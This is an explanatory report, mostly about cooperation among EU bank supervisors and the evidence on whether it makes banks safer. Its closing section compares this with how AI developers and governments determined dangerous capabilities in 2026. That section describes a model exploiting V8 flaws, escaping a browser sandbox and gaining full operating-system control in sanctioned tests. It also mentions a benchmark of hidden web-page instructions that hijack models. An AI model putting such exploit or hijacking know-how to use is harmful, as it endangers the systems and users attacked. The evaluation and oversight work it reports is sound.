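None of this monitoring shows how well supervisors decide on internal models together. The EBA monitors joint decisions on capital, liquidity and recovery plans, but not those on model permissions. The Review Panel excluded model validation in 2010 because an earlier peer review had covered it, and it also excluded cooperation in a crisis.

The findings on capital decisions may apply partly to decisions on models, because many of the same authorities take part and the same consolidating supervisor leads the work. The incentives differ, though, because a host makes the final decision on its subsidiary's extra capital but not on a model. Hosts might therefore work harder on models, or give up sooner if they expect to lose, but the published evidence does not show which.

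Every year the EBA compares the results that banks' internal models produce, and supervisors use the comparison when they review credit risk models. The EBA also collects data on the extra capital that supervisors demand from banks. In its latest sample, problems with approved models accounted for only about 2% of that capital. Supervisors may be satisfied with most of the models they have approved, or they may correct them by other means, such as ordering the bank to change the model. A host that thinks a model is too lenient can ask for more capital, but supervisors seem to rarely use this remedy for problems with models.

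### Why a home supervisor might keep quiet

Some failures of colleges would persist even if every paper arrived on time. The clearest account of them comes from central and eastern Europe, where foreign groups own much of the banking system. The Vienna Initiative brings together the European Commission, representatives of home and host countries, and international lenders such as the IMF and the World Bank. Its *Observations on Cross-border Supervisory Practices* (2012) describes what the Initiative's experts had seen, mainly from the hosts' point of view.

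Host supervisors worried that they would hear about trouble too late. Those outside a college's small core group suspected that its members had information they needed but weren't getting. This mattered most where a small part of the banking group dominated the host's local market. In the EU-wide stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a recession, the EBA used to publish results for the whole banking group but not for each subsidiary. Hosts also did not learn how the parent company was doing on its own.

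Home supervisors also had a worry, ring-fencing. A host ring-fences a subsidiary when it orders the subsidiary to keep its capital or cash instead of sending it to the parent or other parts of the group, for example by stopping dividends or raising the amount of cash the subsidiary must hold. The Vienna Initiative had seen supervisors in many EU countries react to the crisis by trying to keep capital and cash at home. It thought this was rarely best for the countries as a group, and that it could hurt the country that did it if the bank's condition then worsened.

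An example with invented figures shows why a sensible host supervisor might still refuse to release a subsidiary's spare cash. A parent bank in country A needs €300m that its subsidiary in country B can spare. The parent will certainly fail without the money, but has a 50% chance of surviving and repaying the loan if it gets it. If the parent fails, country A loses €2bn and country B loses €100m from the disruption. Country B also loses the €300m if its supervisor has released it.

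| B's supervisor | Expected loss in B | Expected loss in A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the €300m in the subsidiary | €100m | €2.1bn |
| Releases it | €200m | €1.2bn |

B's supervisor protects its own country by keeping the money, although releasing it would be far better for the two countries together. If p is the chance that the parent survives with the loan, B does better by releasing the money only if €400m × (1 − p) is less than €100m, so p must be above 75%. The two countries together do better if €2.4bn × (1 − p) is less than €2.1bn, so p need only be above 12.5%. B's interest therefore conflicts with their joint interest whenever p is between 12.5% and 75%.

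A's supervisor learns of the shortage first. If it tells B, B will keep the money and the parent will fail. If it waits until the transfer has gone through, the parent has an even chance. B's supervisor can work this out too, so it has reason to distrust silence and may block transfers because of a rumour. This fear of late news makes ring-fencing more likely, which gives A's supervisor more reason to delay the news.

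The claim that home supervisors have kept quiet for fear of ring-fencing is an inference. The Vienna Initiative does not make it outright, but does say that a parent bank and its home supervisor may have incentives not to show hosts the group's recovery plan. The de Larosière Group found that supervisors had too often been unwilling to discuss their banks' weaknesses frankly and early as the crisis developed, and that this had eroded trust between them. But it also acknowledged that commercial confidentiality and legal limits make candid discussion difficult, so fear of ring-fencing may not be the whole explanation.

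### Attempts to change the incentives

Country A could solve this by guaranteeing the loan. If A promises to repay the €300m if the parent fails, B's expected loss from releasing the money falls from €200m to €50m, which is less than the €100m it expects to lose by refusing. A also gains, because it expects to lose €1.15bn with the guarantee, compared with €2bn if B keeps the money. A's supervisor then no longer has a reason to hide the shortage, although A's finance ministry has to agree to the guarantee.

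A guarantee is credible only if the country giving it can pay, and Iceland could not have offered a convincing one. Governments also dislike promising money for a crisis that may never happen. In 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision thought a broad international agreement on sharing the costs of a crisis was unlikely in the short term. Its working group could not agree whether countries should share more of the burden or make each part of a bank stand alone. It settled on a middle course, assuming that hosts would probably ring-fence in a crisis and asking banks to be resilient within each country beforehand. That protects B, but money that has to be kept in B beforehand cannot help the parent in a crisis.

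The Vienna Initiative favoured more modest measures. It wanted supervisors to tell each other before they acted, follow communication plans they had already tested, and approve recovery plans together. It also wanted finance ministries and central banks to join discussions that might end in a request for public money, although their participation had not been very successful. A host country expected to help pay for a rescue, it argued, should have a corresponding say in supervision in normal times. The Nordic and Baltic countries had put this idea into a non-binding agreement, under which a host would contribute only to the extent that it had gained influence over the bank's supervision before the crisis.

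Recovery plans are the best documented of these remedies. Supervisors now try to reach a joint decision on each group's plan, so host supervisors can see it, which the Vienna Initiative had feared they would not. According to the EBA, the decisions in 2018 generally rested on thorough assessments, though many plans still needed to be made more practical.

It is harder to tell whether home supervisors now pass on bad news sooner. In the six colleges that the EBA followed in 2025, members discussed early warning signs such as worsening loans and falling capital ratios. That is encouraging, but a supervisor gives up little by sharing a falling ratio when the bank is in no danger. Home supervisors are most tempted to wait in the last days before a bank runs out of cash, and routine meetings reveal very little about how they would act then.

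The EBA's presence seems to have helped. The Vienna Initiative observed that colleges with host countries worked best when a reasonably senior EBA official attended, because the other participants were less inclined to neglect the hosts. Formal mediation was almost non-existent in 2012, but the EBA had sometimes settled matters informally. Some participants doubted that it was neutral or knew enough about local conditions. It also could not mediate over taxpayers' money, which is often the real subject of the supervisors' disputes.

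### When information flows and little follows

The EU has a second set of colleges, for fighting money laundering, that offers a useful comparison. Since 2020, anti-money-laundering supervisors have formed a college for each financial firm that operates in at least three EU countries. There were 258 of these colleges in May 2025, almost half of them for banks.

EBA's *Report on the Functioning of AML/CFT Colleges in 2024-25* (2025) contains a grade for each of six tasks the EBA had set. ("AML/CFT" stands for anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism.)

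| Task | Progress |
|---|---|
| Set up the college, its membership and its written agreement | Largely implemented |
| Improve discussions at meetings | Largely implemented |
| Cooperate between meetings | Largely implemented |
| Match the frequency and form of meetings to the firm's risk | Partially implemented |
| Look for problems that need a common approach | Partially implemented |
| Learn from each other's methods of supervision | Not implemented |

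Most members of the colleges that the EBA followed closely were sharing meaningful information. But only 19% of all the colleges, or about 49, reported agreeing on a common approach or joint action, such as inspecting a firm together or focusing on the same weakness.

Many firms may have no problem that calls for joint action, so that percentage does not measure how often colleges succeed. Individual cases are more informative. In one college, several authorities found similar problems at the same firm, but nobody tried to align the corrections they demanded. In another, members agreed on a common response to a shared problem, but the response proved insufficient. The college did not consider anything stronger, and the problem remained unresolved.

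The EBA found practical reasons for this. Most of the authorities leading these colleges did not make common concerns a separate agenda item, and rarely summarised what members had said or looked for patterns in it. Some representatives knew too little about their own authority's recent work on the firm. Many colleges also met every year regardless of risk, which left supervisors less time for the riskiest firms.

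The law probably matters too. Members of a money-laundering college may agree on a common approach, but they have no deadline for trying to reach a joint decision, and no authority decides for all of them if they do nothing. The supervisors who set banks' capital requirements have both a deadline and a rule for deadlock. In 2018 some of their colleges dealt with banks with weak controls against money laundering, and the EBA saw members jointly adopt measures that included extra capital. These cases suggest that supervisors are more likely to act together when they already have a decision to make, but the comparison is not controlled, because the banks were different and their problems may have been more serious.

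The EBA responded by publishing recommendations and examples of good practice, and then repeating them. It found that by 2025 most supervisors had not yet followed most of them. A new EU agency, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority, took over the monitoring on 1 January 2026. From July 2027 the colleges will have a firmer basis in EU legislation, but their rules will be very similar to the present ones.

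## Does cooperation between supervisors make banks safer?

A college of supervisors can meet on time and share honest figures without making the bank any safer. Economists have tested whether cooperation helps by comparing banks whose supervisors cooperate to different degrees. Their evidence suggests that cooperation makes smaller international banks safer, has no clear benefit for the largest ones, and adds some risk for countries outside the agreements.

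### Gains and costs

Beck and Wagner argue in *Supranational Supervision* that countries gain most from joint supervision when a bank failure in one badly damages the others, and least when failures cost them very different amounts. A national supervisor has little reason to count damage abroad, so it may be more lenient than the countries together would want. Cooperation can correct this, but a common standard may suit none of them well if their costs differ.

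A small invented model makes the comparison exact. Suppose A's supervisor would by itself choose a capital requirement of 10%, and B's would choose 12%. Moving away from its preferred figure costs a country half the square of the distance. Each extra percentage point of capital in one country is worth *e* to the other, because a failure there becomes less likely. If both must use the same requirement, the best choice is the average of their preferred figures plus *e*, and their combined gain compared with acting separately is

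gain = e² − d²

where *d* is half the difference between their preferred figures, here 1. Cooperation pays only if *e* is greater than *d*.

| | Large spillovers (e = 2) | Small spillovers (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Best common requirement | 13% | 11.5% |
| Benefit from the change in the other country's requirement, both countries together | 8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of leaving their preferred figures | 5 | 1.25 |
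| Net gain | 3 | −0.75 |

The loss *d*² arises only because the countries must use the same figure. If each country could add *e* to its own preferred requirement, the gain would be *e*², which is never negative. Supervisors can do this with extra capital, but have much less freedom to do so with a shared model, so joint model decisions should be hardest to justify between very different countries. Conditions that apply to only one country, such as adding crash years to B's data, reduce the loss.

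The theory doesn't guarantee that cooperation makes banks safer. In a VoxEU article, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner note that a supervisor may be too strict when foreigners own the banks it supervises. The host in the mortgage example had the same incentive. In the model, *e* is then negative, and a good agreement would lower the requirement, making the bank a little riskier but the two countries together better off.

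### Which countries cooperate

The same three economists, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, studied agreements signed by 93 countries in *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* (2022). According to the working-paper version, they searched supervisors' websites and official documents for agreements from 1995 to 2013. The countries form 4,278 pairs, and the economists found that 522 of these, or about 12%, had an agreement by 2013. They assumed there was no agreement where they found no information.

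They graded the intensity of cooperation from zero to four. A pair with no agreement scored zero, a memorandum on sharing information and inspecting banks scored one, a supervisory college two, a memorandum on crisis management three, and a common supervisor four. A pair with several agreements got the score of the most intensive one. The economists knew the type of agreement for 441 pairs, and for 220 of these it was a college.

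The pattern broadly fits the theory. Beck and colleagues built one index of how badly a bank failure in one country could hurt another. It drew on the two countries' shares in each other's banking systems, whether they had a large global bank in common, how closely their stock markets fell together, and whether they shared a currency or had a fixed exchange rate. A second index measured how much the countries differed in areas such as language, law, income and political preferences. A one-standard-deviation increase in the first index raised the probability of an agreement by 9 percentage points, while the same increase in the second lowered it by 6.

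Two countries were less likely to have a cooperation agreement when one country's banks mattered much more in the other than the reverse. A small host country in such a pair may need cooperation badly, while the home supervisor has little to gain from it.

### The effect on a bank's stability

Banks from the same country have subsidiaries in different places, so an agreement between two supervisors affects some of them much more than others. Beck and colleagues therefore measured cooperation separately for each of 197 parent banks. Their index is the share of the bank's foreign subsidiary assets in countries whose supervisors have an agreement with the home supervisor.

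Suppose the group from the mortgage example has foreign assets of €10bn in B, €20bn in C and €20bn in D. If A's supervisor has agreements with B and C, the index is 0.6, the sample average. If it then signs one with D, the index rises by 0.4 to 1, slightly less than one standard deviation (0.445). The index doesn't measure how closely supervisors cooperate, so a limited memorandum counts as much as a supervisory college.

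To measure stability, the economists used the Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + capital ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of the return on assets

A bank's Z-score is an estimate of how many standard deviations its profits would have to fall to wipe out its capital. A bank with a 1% return on assets, capital of 7% of its assets, and a standard deviation of returns of 0.5 percentage points has a Z-score of (1 + 7) ÷ 0.5, or 16. If its profits became steadier and the standard deviation fell to 0.4, the score would rise to 20.

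A one-standard-deviation increase in the cooperation index was associated with a Z-score about 24% higher, or about 27% if the regression's logarithms are converted exactly. The calculation compares each bank with its own average over the period and removes trends common to all banks, so the result does not simply reflect safer banks coming from more cooperative countries. The improvement came from steadier profits. The economists found no significant change in capital or profitability, which makes sense if supervisors already watch capital ratios closely and cooperation mainly helps them see what a bank is lending on.

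But the Z-score has weaknesses. The economists calculated the standard deviation over only three years at a time, so one unusual year can move it a lot. The score can also make a bank look safe while it earns steady profits on bad loans, before the borrowers stop paying. As a check, they measured the average fall in a bank's share price on the days when its country's bank shares did worst. More cooperation was also associated with smaller falls, although this test covered only listed banks, about a third of the sample.

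### Did cooperation come first?

Supervisors may sign an agreement because a bank is already in trouble, which would make cooperation look worse than it is. A bank may also shrink its business in countries where supervisors start to cooperate, and that would distort the comparison too.

Beck and colleagues therefore looked for something that makes two countries more likely to cooperate but has no direct connection with any particular bank, and chose voting in the United Nations General Assembly. Countries that vote alike are more likely to have an agreement, and a bank is unlikely to influence how its government votes. They used these votes to predict how likely each pair of countries was to cooperate. They then calculated the index for each bank using the subsidiaries it had at the start of the period, before the bank could react to later agreements.

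Predicted cooperation was also associated with higher Z-scores, and the estimated effect was larger than in the simple comparison. This fits the suspicion that supervisors often turn to each other when banks are weak. But the statistical evidence was borderline, with a 5.2% probability of a result at least this strong if cooperation had no effect. The method also assumes that friendly relations between governments help banks only through supervision, when they might also help in other ways, such as by making trade and investment safer. The economists say they can't provide conclusive evidence of a causal effect.

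### Smaller banks benefit, the largest may not

When Beck and colleagues split the banks in half by size, they found a positive effect only in the smaller half. There, a one-standard-deviation increase in cooperation was associated with a Z-score 53% higher by their approximation, or about 70% higher by exact conversion. Within that half, the effect was significant only for banks with a large share of their assets abroad. Banks in the smaller half still had average assets of $22.2bn, according to VoxEU.

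The economists ran most of their further tests, including the one using United Nations votes, only on the smaller half of the banks, so those tests can't show that cooperation makes the largest banks safer. Among the smaller banks, cooperation was more effective when both supervisors were strict, and its estimated effect more than doubled if qualified outside auditors had to check either the parent's or the subsidiary's accounts. The effect did not weaken during the 2008 financial crisis.

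A bank with subsidiaries in many countries may be too complex for its supervisors to understand, even when they share information. When the economists divided the sample by number of subsidiaries instead of size, they found that cooperation worked only for banks with few subsidiaries, which supports this explanation. But a bank with many subsidiaries also has more places to move its risks, which could also explain the result.

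### Risk moves to countries outside the agreement

Suppose A's supervisor starts to cooperate with B's and C's but not with D's. If this makes it harder for the bank to hide risky lending in B and C, the bank may do more of that lending in D. The consolidated group would then look little safer, even though supervision in B and C had worked.

In *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage*, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025) studied 268 cooperation agreements between supervisors and found that banking groups moved lending and risk into subsidiaries in countries outside the agreements. This distorted a country's foreign lending by 21% on average, and by more where supervision was weak.

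An earlier version, *Incomplete coverage in supervisory cooperation and cooperation externalities* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2023), shows how the test works. In 2008 Royal Bank of Scotland had subsidiaries in nine countries, of which only Mexico had a cooperation agreement with the United Kingdom. In 2009 the United Kingdom signed agreements with Ireland, Poland and Romania. The share of the bank's foreign assets outside Argentina that was covered by agreements rose from 0.1% to 93%. Cooperation between Argentina and the United Kingdom had not changed, but the bank now had a stronger reason to take its risks in Argentina.

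The economists looked for such a response across 113 banking groups. In their strictest test, they compared two subsidiaries in the same country whose parents also shared a home country. A boom in Argentina or a new law in the United Kingdom would affect both subsidiaries, so it couldn't explain why one grew faster. The rest of their groups operated in different places, so other agreements affected the two subsidiaries to different degrees.

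Beck and colleagues found that a subsidiary's lending rose by 20% when cooperation elsewhere in its group increased by one standard deviation. The subsidiary also borrowed more relative to its capital, with no sign that it offset this by making safer or more profitable loans. The shift was smaller if the subsidiary's own supervisor cooperated with the home supervisor or with the group's other hosts. The slides *Incomplete Supervisory Coverage*, by Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, extend the data to 2019 and put the increase at 15%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

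Individual loans show the same pattern. Large loans to companies are often syndicated, meaning that several banks share them, and a banking group can choose which subsidiary provides its part. Groups were more likely to use a given subsidiary when agreements covered more of their other operations, and the effect was stronger for riskier loans.

Two countries can gain from cooperating even when their agreement harms other countries by more. Suppose an agreement reduces expected losses in A and B by €50m, raises them in D by €40m, and costs €15m a year to run. A and B gain €35m and will sign it, but the three countries together lose €5m. *Cooperation Externalities* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, November 2022) estimated that two countries were 26 percentage points more likely to cooperate because they ignored harm to other countries. The 2023 version puts the figure at 11 points, so the estimate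 depends heavily on the method.

Beck and colleagues suggest three remedies. Countries could match an agreement to the places where a bank operates, bring as many countries as possible into one agreement, or at least consult supervisors elsewhere before signing. An EU college follows the first idea more closely than an agreement between two countries does, because it is built around one banking group. But D's supervisor has no vote on the college's joint decisions, and the bank can still have a reason to move risk to D.

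### What borrowers gain

More lending can be good for the country that receives it. In *Supervisory arbitrage and real effects*, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025) studied the borrowers, using 1,617 syndicated loans between 1995 and 2020. They compared loans to the same company in the same year, so the company's overall need for money could not explain differences between those loans.

Companies got larger and cheaper loans when the lenders' banking groups faced more supervisory cooperation elsewhere. An increase of one standard deviation in cooperation reduced the interest margin on a typical loan from about 1.62 percentage points to 1.20. The estimated effect on loan size is too large to take literally, since it would make a loan about 24 times as big. The measure averages cooperation over all the lenders in a syndicate, so it may partly reflect which banks were lending.

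Safer and more profitable companies benefited most, as did those that had borrowed from the same banks before. Borrowers then invested more, spent more on research and earned higher profits, but their workforces grew more slowly. The economists think this may be because cheaper finance led companies to buy machinery instead of hiring people. These results come from fewer than 300 observations, and all the companies were large enough to borrow from a syndicate.

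The finding that safer companies benefit seems to contradict the earlier one about riskier loans. Beck and colleagues explain that the earlier study grouped loans by the subsidiary that recorded them, wherever the borrower was, while this one looked at borrowers in the subsidiary's own country. A subsidiary in D might lend to D's best companies and also take on risky loans to companies abroad. D's companies would gain while its depositors faced more risk, which may help explain why some countries keep supervision loose.

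### Evidence from a single supervisor

In 2014 the ECB took over supervision of the largest euro-area banks, while smaller ones stayed under national supervisors. Researchers can study the effects of this much closer form of cooperation by comparing the two groups.

Bangor University's *Study shows that the Banking Union has contributed to reduced bank risk* describes one such comparison, of 746 European banks between 2011 and 2018. Banks under the ECB reduced their credit risk more than banks under national supervisors did. The researchers conclude that central supervision works better. But the ECB took over the largest banks, which also faced other reforms after the financial crisis, so supervision may not explain all of the difference.

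In *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-taking*, Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2019) studied loans to individual companies using 15 European credit registers. Under central supervision by the ECB, banks lent less to companies with high credit risk and more to companies that had kept up their payments. The change was strongest for banks in financially stressed countries. Central supervision also offset the extra risky lending that low interest rates encouraged.

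*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) is the study closest to joint model decisions. It examines German banks that use internal models and companies that borrowed from at least two of them, including one that moved to ECB supervision and one that did not. A company's probability of defaulting in the next year (PD) does not depend on which bank estimates it, so the banks' PD estimates for the same company should agree on average.

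Before the ECB took over, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than the smaller banks did for loans to the same company, although the larger banks' loss rates were 0.6 percentage points higher. After the ECB took over, the larger banks' risk weights rose by about 7 points relative to those at the smaller banks, and the gap largely disappeared. On a €100m loan, 7 points means an extra €560,000 of capital at the 8% minimum. The larger banks' estimates of the probability of default also rose, by 4.1%. Their loss rates did not change, so the loans had apparently not become riskier.

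Haselmann and colleagues considered two possible reasons why national supervisors had accepted the lower figures. The supervisors might have been protecting weak banks to help the local economy, or large banks might have had more influence over them. The study found no similar advantage for banks with high losses, so the evidence points towards large banks' influence.

They also examined who sat on the ECB's supervisory teams. A German bank with subsidiaries elsewhere in the euro area has more foreign supervisors on its team than a similar bank whose subsidiaries are outside the euro area. Banks with a smaller share of domestic supervisors reported higher risk weights and probabilities of default after the change. This gives some support to involving host supervisors in model decisions, because foreign supervisors may be less willing to accept a large bank's optimistic estimates. But these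 supervisors all worked for a single authority, and none had to sign a joint decision on behalf of another country.

Although the estimates were higher, the models of banks under the ECB became worse, for less risky loans, at distinguishing borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not. Their PD estimates also moved closer together, with the standard deviation falling 6% relative to the other banks. Haselmann and colleagues conclude that the ECB treated banks more equally but knew less about them. That is an argument for keeping local supervisors such as B's involved.

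Risk also moved, as it did in the studies of international agreements. The larger banks cut their lending to the same company by about 10% more than the smaller ones did, and they cut lending to risky companies the most. Smaller banks took over much of this business and ended up with almost all the risky corporate bonds. A small bank is usually easier to close if it fails, but it may have weaker systems for managing risk. Companies that had depended on the larger banks lost sales and jobs.

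### Different answers to the same question

Internal models gave different results across the EU as well as within Germany. *Heterogeneity of Bank Risk Weights in the EU* (Turk-Ariss, 2017) compared major EU banks' risk weights by loan type and borrower country, and found initial evidence of wide variation. Some of this variation is justified, because risk weights on loans to companies did respond to how risky a typical company was. A gap between a Spanish and a Dutch bank might therefore come from their borrowers, their models or what their supervisors were willing to accept, and average risk weights cannot show which.

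The EBA's yearly benchmarking is meant to help supervisors identify banks whose models underestimate their capital requirements. Under Article 78 of the CRD, banks report their models' results for the same benchmark portfolios. If a bank's results are far from those of its peers, its supervisor must investigate why. The supervisor must then act if the bank is clearly underestimating its requirement for reasons other than real differences in risk.

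This could help B's supervisor in an argument about a PD of 0.5%. If most banks estimated about 1.0% for similar mortgages, the bank would need to explain why its estimate was lower. But comparing banks' models with each other cannot reveal a mistake that they all share. If every bank had left the last housing crash out of its data, a PD of 0.5% would look normal. The directive also warns supervisors not to push banks towards one preferred method or encourage herd behaviour, since a system in which every bank makes the same mistake may be more fragile than one in which banks make different mistakes.

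The benchmarking compares banks rather than supervisors' decisions. Haselmann and colleagues come closer to comparing decisions because they observe the same company at different banks, but they did so only for German banks. For the rest of the euro area, they used figures for whole banks and found similar effects on average. Neither approach can show how often a home supervisor approves a model that a host would have refused.

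### The comparison nobody has made

The studies of agreements cannot answer that question either. They group colleges with memoranda and common supervisors, and they count a college that discusses its papers properly the same as one that receives them the day before a meeting. Their data end between 2013 and 2020, so they cover at most the first few years of the current EU procedure. None of the studies records which models went through a joint decision.

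The ECB's takeover in 2014 offers a possible test. A French bank with an Italian subsidiary then stopped needing a joint decision on a shared model, while an Austrian bank with a Hungarian subsidiary still needed one. Researchers could use confidential loan records to compare how the two kinds of group changed their PD estimates for companies that borrowed from both. They would have to choose the companies and groups carefully, because the Hungarian and Italian economies also developed differently, and the ECB became the home supervisor in both cases.

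They would also need the original estimates, the hosts' objections and the conditions in the final decision. Otherwise a host that persuaded the home supervisor to correct a model early would look the same as a host that had never objected. They would have to follow the borrowers through at least one bad year to know whether the corrected estimate was better.

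## Who now decides that an AI model has reached a dangerous capability

In late 2026, the companies that build the most capable AI models also make most of the decisions about whether those models have become dangerous. Governments have no procedure for AI like the one bank supervisors follow when they disagree about a bank's probability of default (PD), which establishes who has to settle the disagreement and by when.

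A capability determination is a formal finding on whether an AI model has reached a defined level of dangerous capability, called the capability threshold. The threshold might be the ability to break into well-protected computers without human help. Reaching it triggers stricter duties or a halt.

Making and using a determination takes three steps: measuring what the model can do, usually by testing it; judging whether the results meet the threshold; and attaching a consequence, such as stronger safeguards, narrower access or a pause in training. An AI developer can take all three steps alone, but in banking they fall to different parties. The bank estimates its borrowers' probability of default (PD), the supervisors decide whether the estimate is good enough, and a formula set by law converts it into a capital requirement.

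### OpenAI's first Critical finding

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model at the High capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the next level, Critical, also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends which safeguards to require.

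In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach it.

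Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer, and in the operating system it went from ordinary user access to full control.

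These results alone do not justify a Critical finding, because the first condition refers to many critical systems and OpenAI described successes against only a few. Its staff had to judge that Astra could do to other systems what it had done to one browser and one operating system. That judgement seems reasonable, but another assessor might have wanted to see results against a power grid's control software or a bank's payment system first.

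In response to the Critical finding, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened its safeguards, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers. It also decided that the new safeguards were good enough for a wider release. The finding delayed OpenAI's own product, which is some evidence that the company made it in good faith. The decision about safeguards is harder to trust because it suited the company commercially, as a low estimated probability of default suits a bank.

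### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new one.

Anthropic (2026) placed Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, between the two. It treats the model as having reached CB-1, which is slightly different from finding that it has. When it assessed an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes this threshold. It decided to act as if capable models do, and it uses real-time filters to try to block such help.

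To judge whether Opus 5.5 had reached the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic relied heavily on experts who probed the model for dangerous abilities. They found that it struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on the abstracts, and made scientific errors that a user without the right expertise would miss. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold but still restricted access to some of its biology abilities, so a developer can impose restrictions that its own threshold does not require.

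Another threshold covers AI that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up their work. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score 85%. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran its own tests, and Anthropic reports that the findings were consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion.

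Smaller models get a lighter examination. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5.5 less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, and reasoned that if Opus was below the higher thresholds, Sonnet must be too. To assess weapons risk in the still smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, it used only automated tests. This approach saves work and is usually sound, but larger models do not always score higher. In one part of a test on RNA sequences, Haiku did better than two larger Claude models.

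MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside examination of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, raises the concern that Anthropic's CB-2 findings depend on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. The reviewers knew of no new automated CB-2 test since May 2026. Human experts are probably better than an automated test at judging whether a model can replace a human expert, but an outsider cannot easily repeat their work.

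The other difficulty is that the developer can reword the threshold. A bank can't rewrite the capital formula, though it can argue for a lower probability of default (PD). According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic had earlier described CB-2 in terms of helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. It then changed the test to whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, and called this a clarification. ConductAtlas, a third-party tracker of company documents, gives its own record only medium confidence. If that record is right, the new threshold looks harder to meet.

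### The United States: a secret threshold and voluntary tests

The American government can make its own determination. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, determines which models qualify after consulting other officials.

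The determination has very little effect unless the developer cooperates. A developer may ask whether its model is covered, and may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways dangerous models could go undetected: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. Outsiders also know little about how the scheme works. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary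 tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised the testing framework by early August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

The US government has also forced a developer to restrict access to its models. On 12 June, ten days after the order on voluntary tests, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

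The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5. It considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. The government imposed these drastic restrictions without publishing either a measurement or a threshold, and the Commerce Department lifted them about three weeks later. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

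The American civilian body for testing AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. Until this autumn it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but American officials now write "super intelligence" where others write "artificial intelligence". CAISSI helps to build tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one with 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Its makers have kept the test private so that models cannot learn it in advance.

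CAISSI is small and rather weak. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its yearly budget at $10m, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear politicians could soften the center's findings, while others hope the connection will bring it more money.

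For now the US administration relies mainly on AI companies. In September six of them signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The government has not explained how it will check compliance. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, may propose something firmer. It has 120 days to make recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

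Some states have gone further than the federal government. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, and that a draft federal bill would temporarily override certain state AI laws. California requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model has reached a catastrophic level of capability, but lets them define that level. Developers therefore still make the determinations, though the law makes them more visible.

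### Britain, the EU and the network of institutes

The UK AI Security Institute tests models built abroad, including American ones, with the developers' cooperation. It cannot order developers to change or withdraw a model, but its work can influence their decisions. Anthropic, for example, tests its models on a benchmark that the institute created with its American counterpart and a security company. The benchmark measures how easily hidden instructions in a web page or email can hijack a model.

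The European Commission has much stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can itself evaluate a general-purpose model and restrict the model's access to the EU market. It can therefore perform all three acts, though it can perform the last only within that market.

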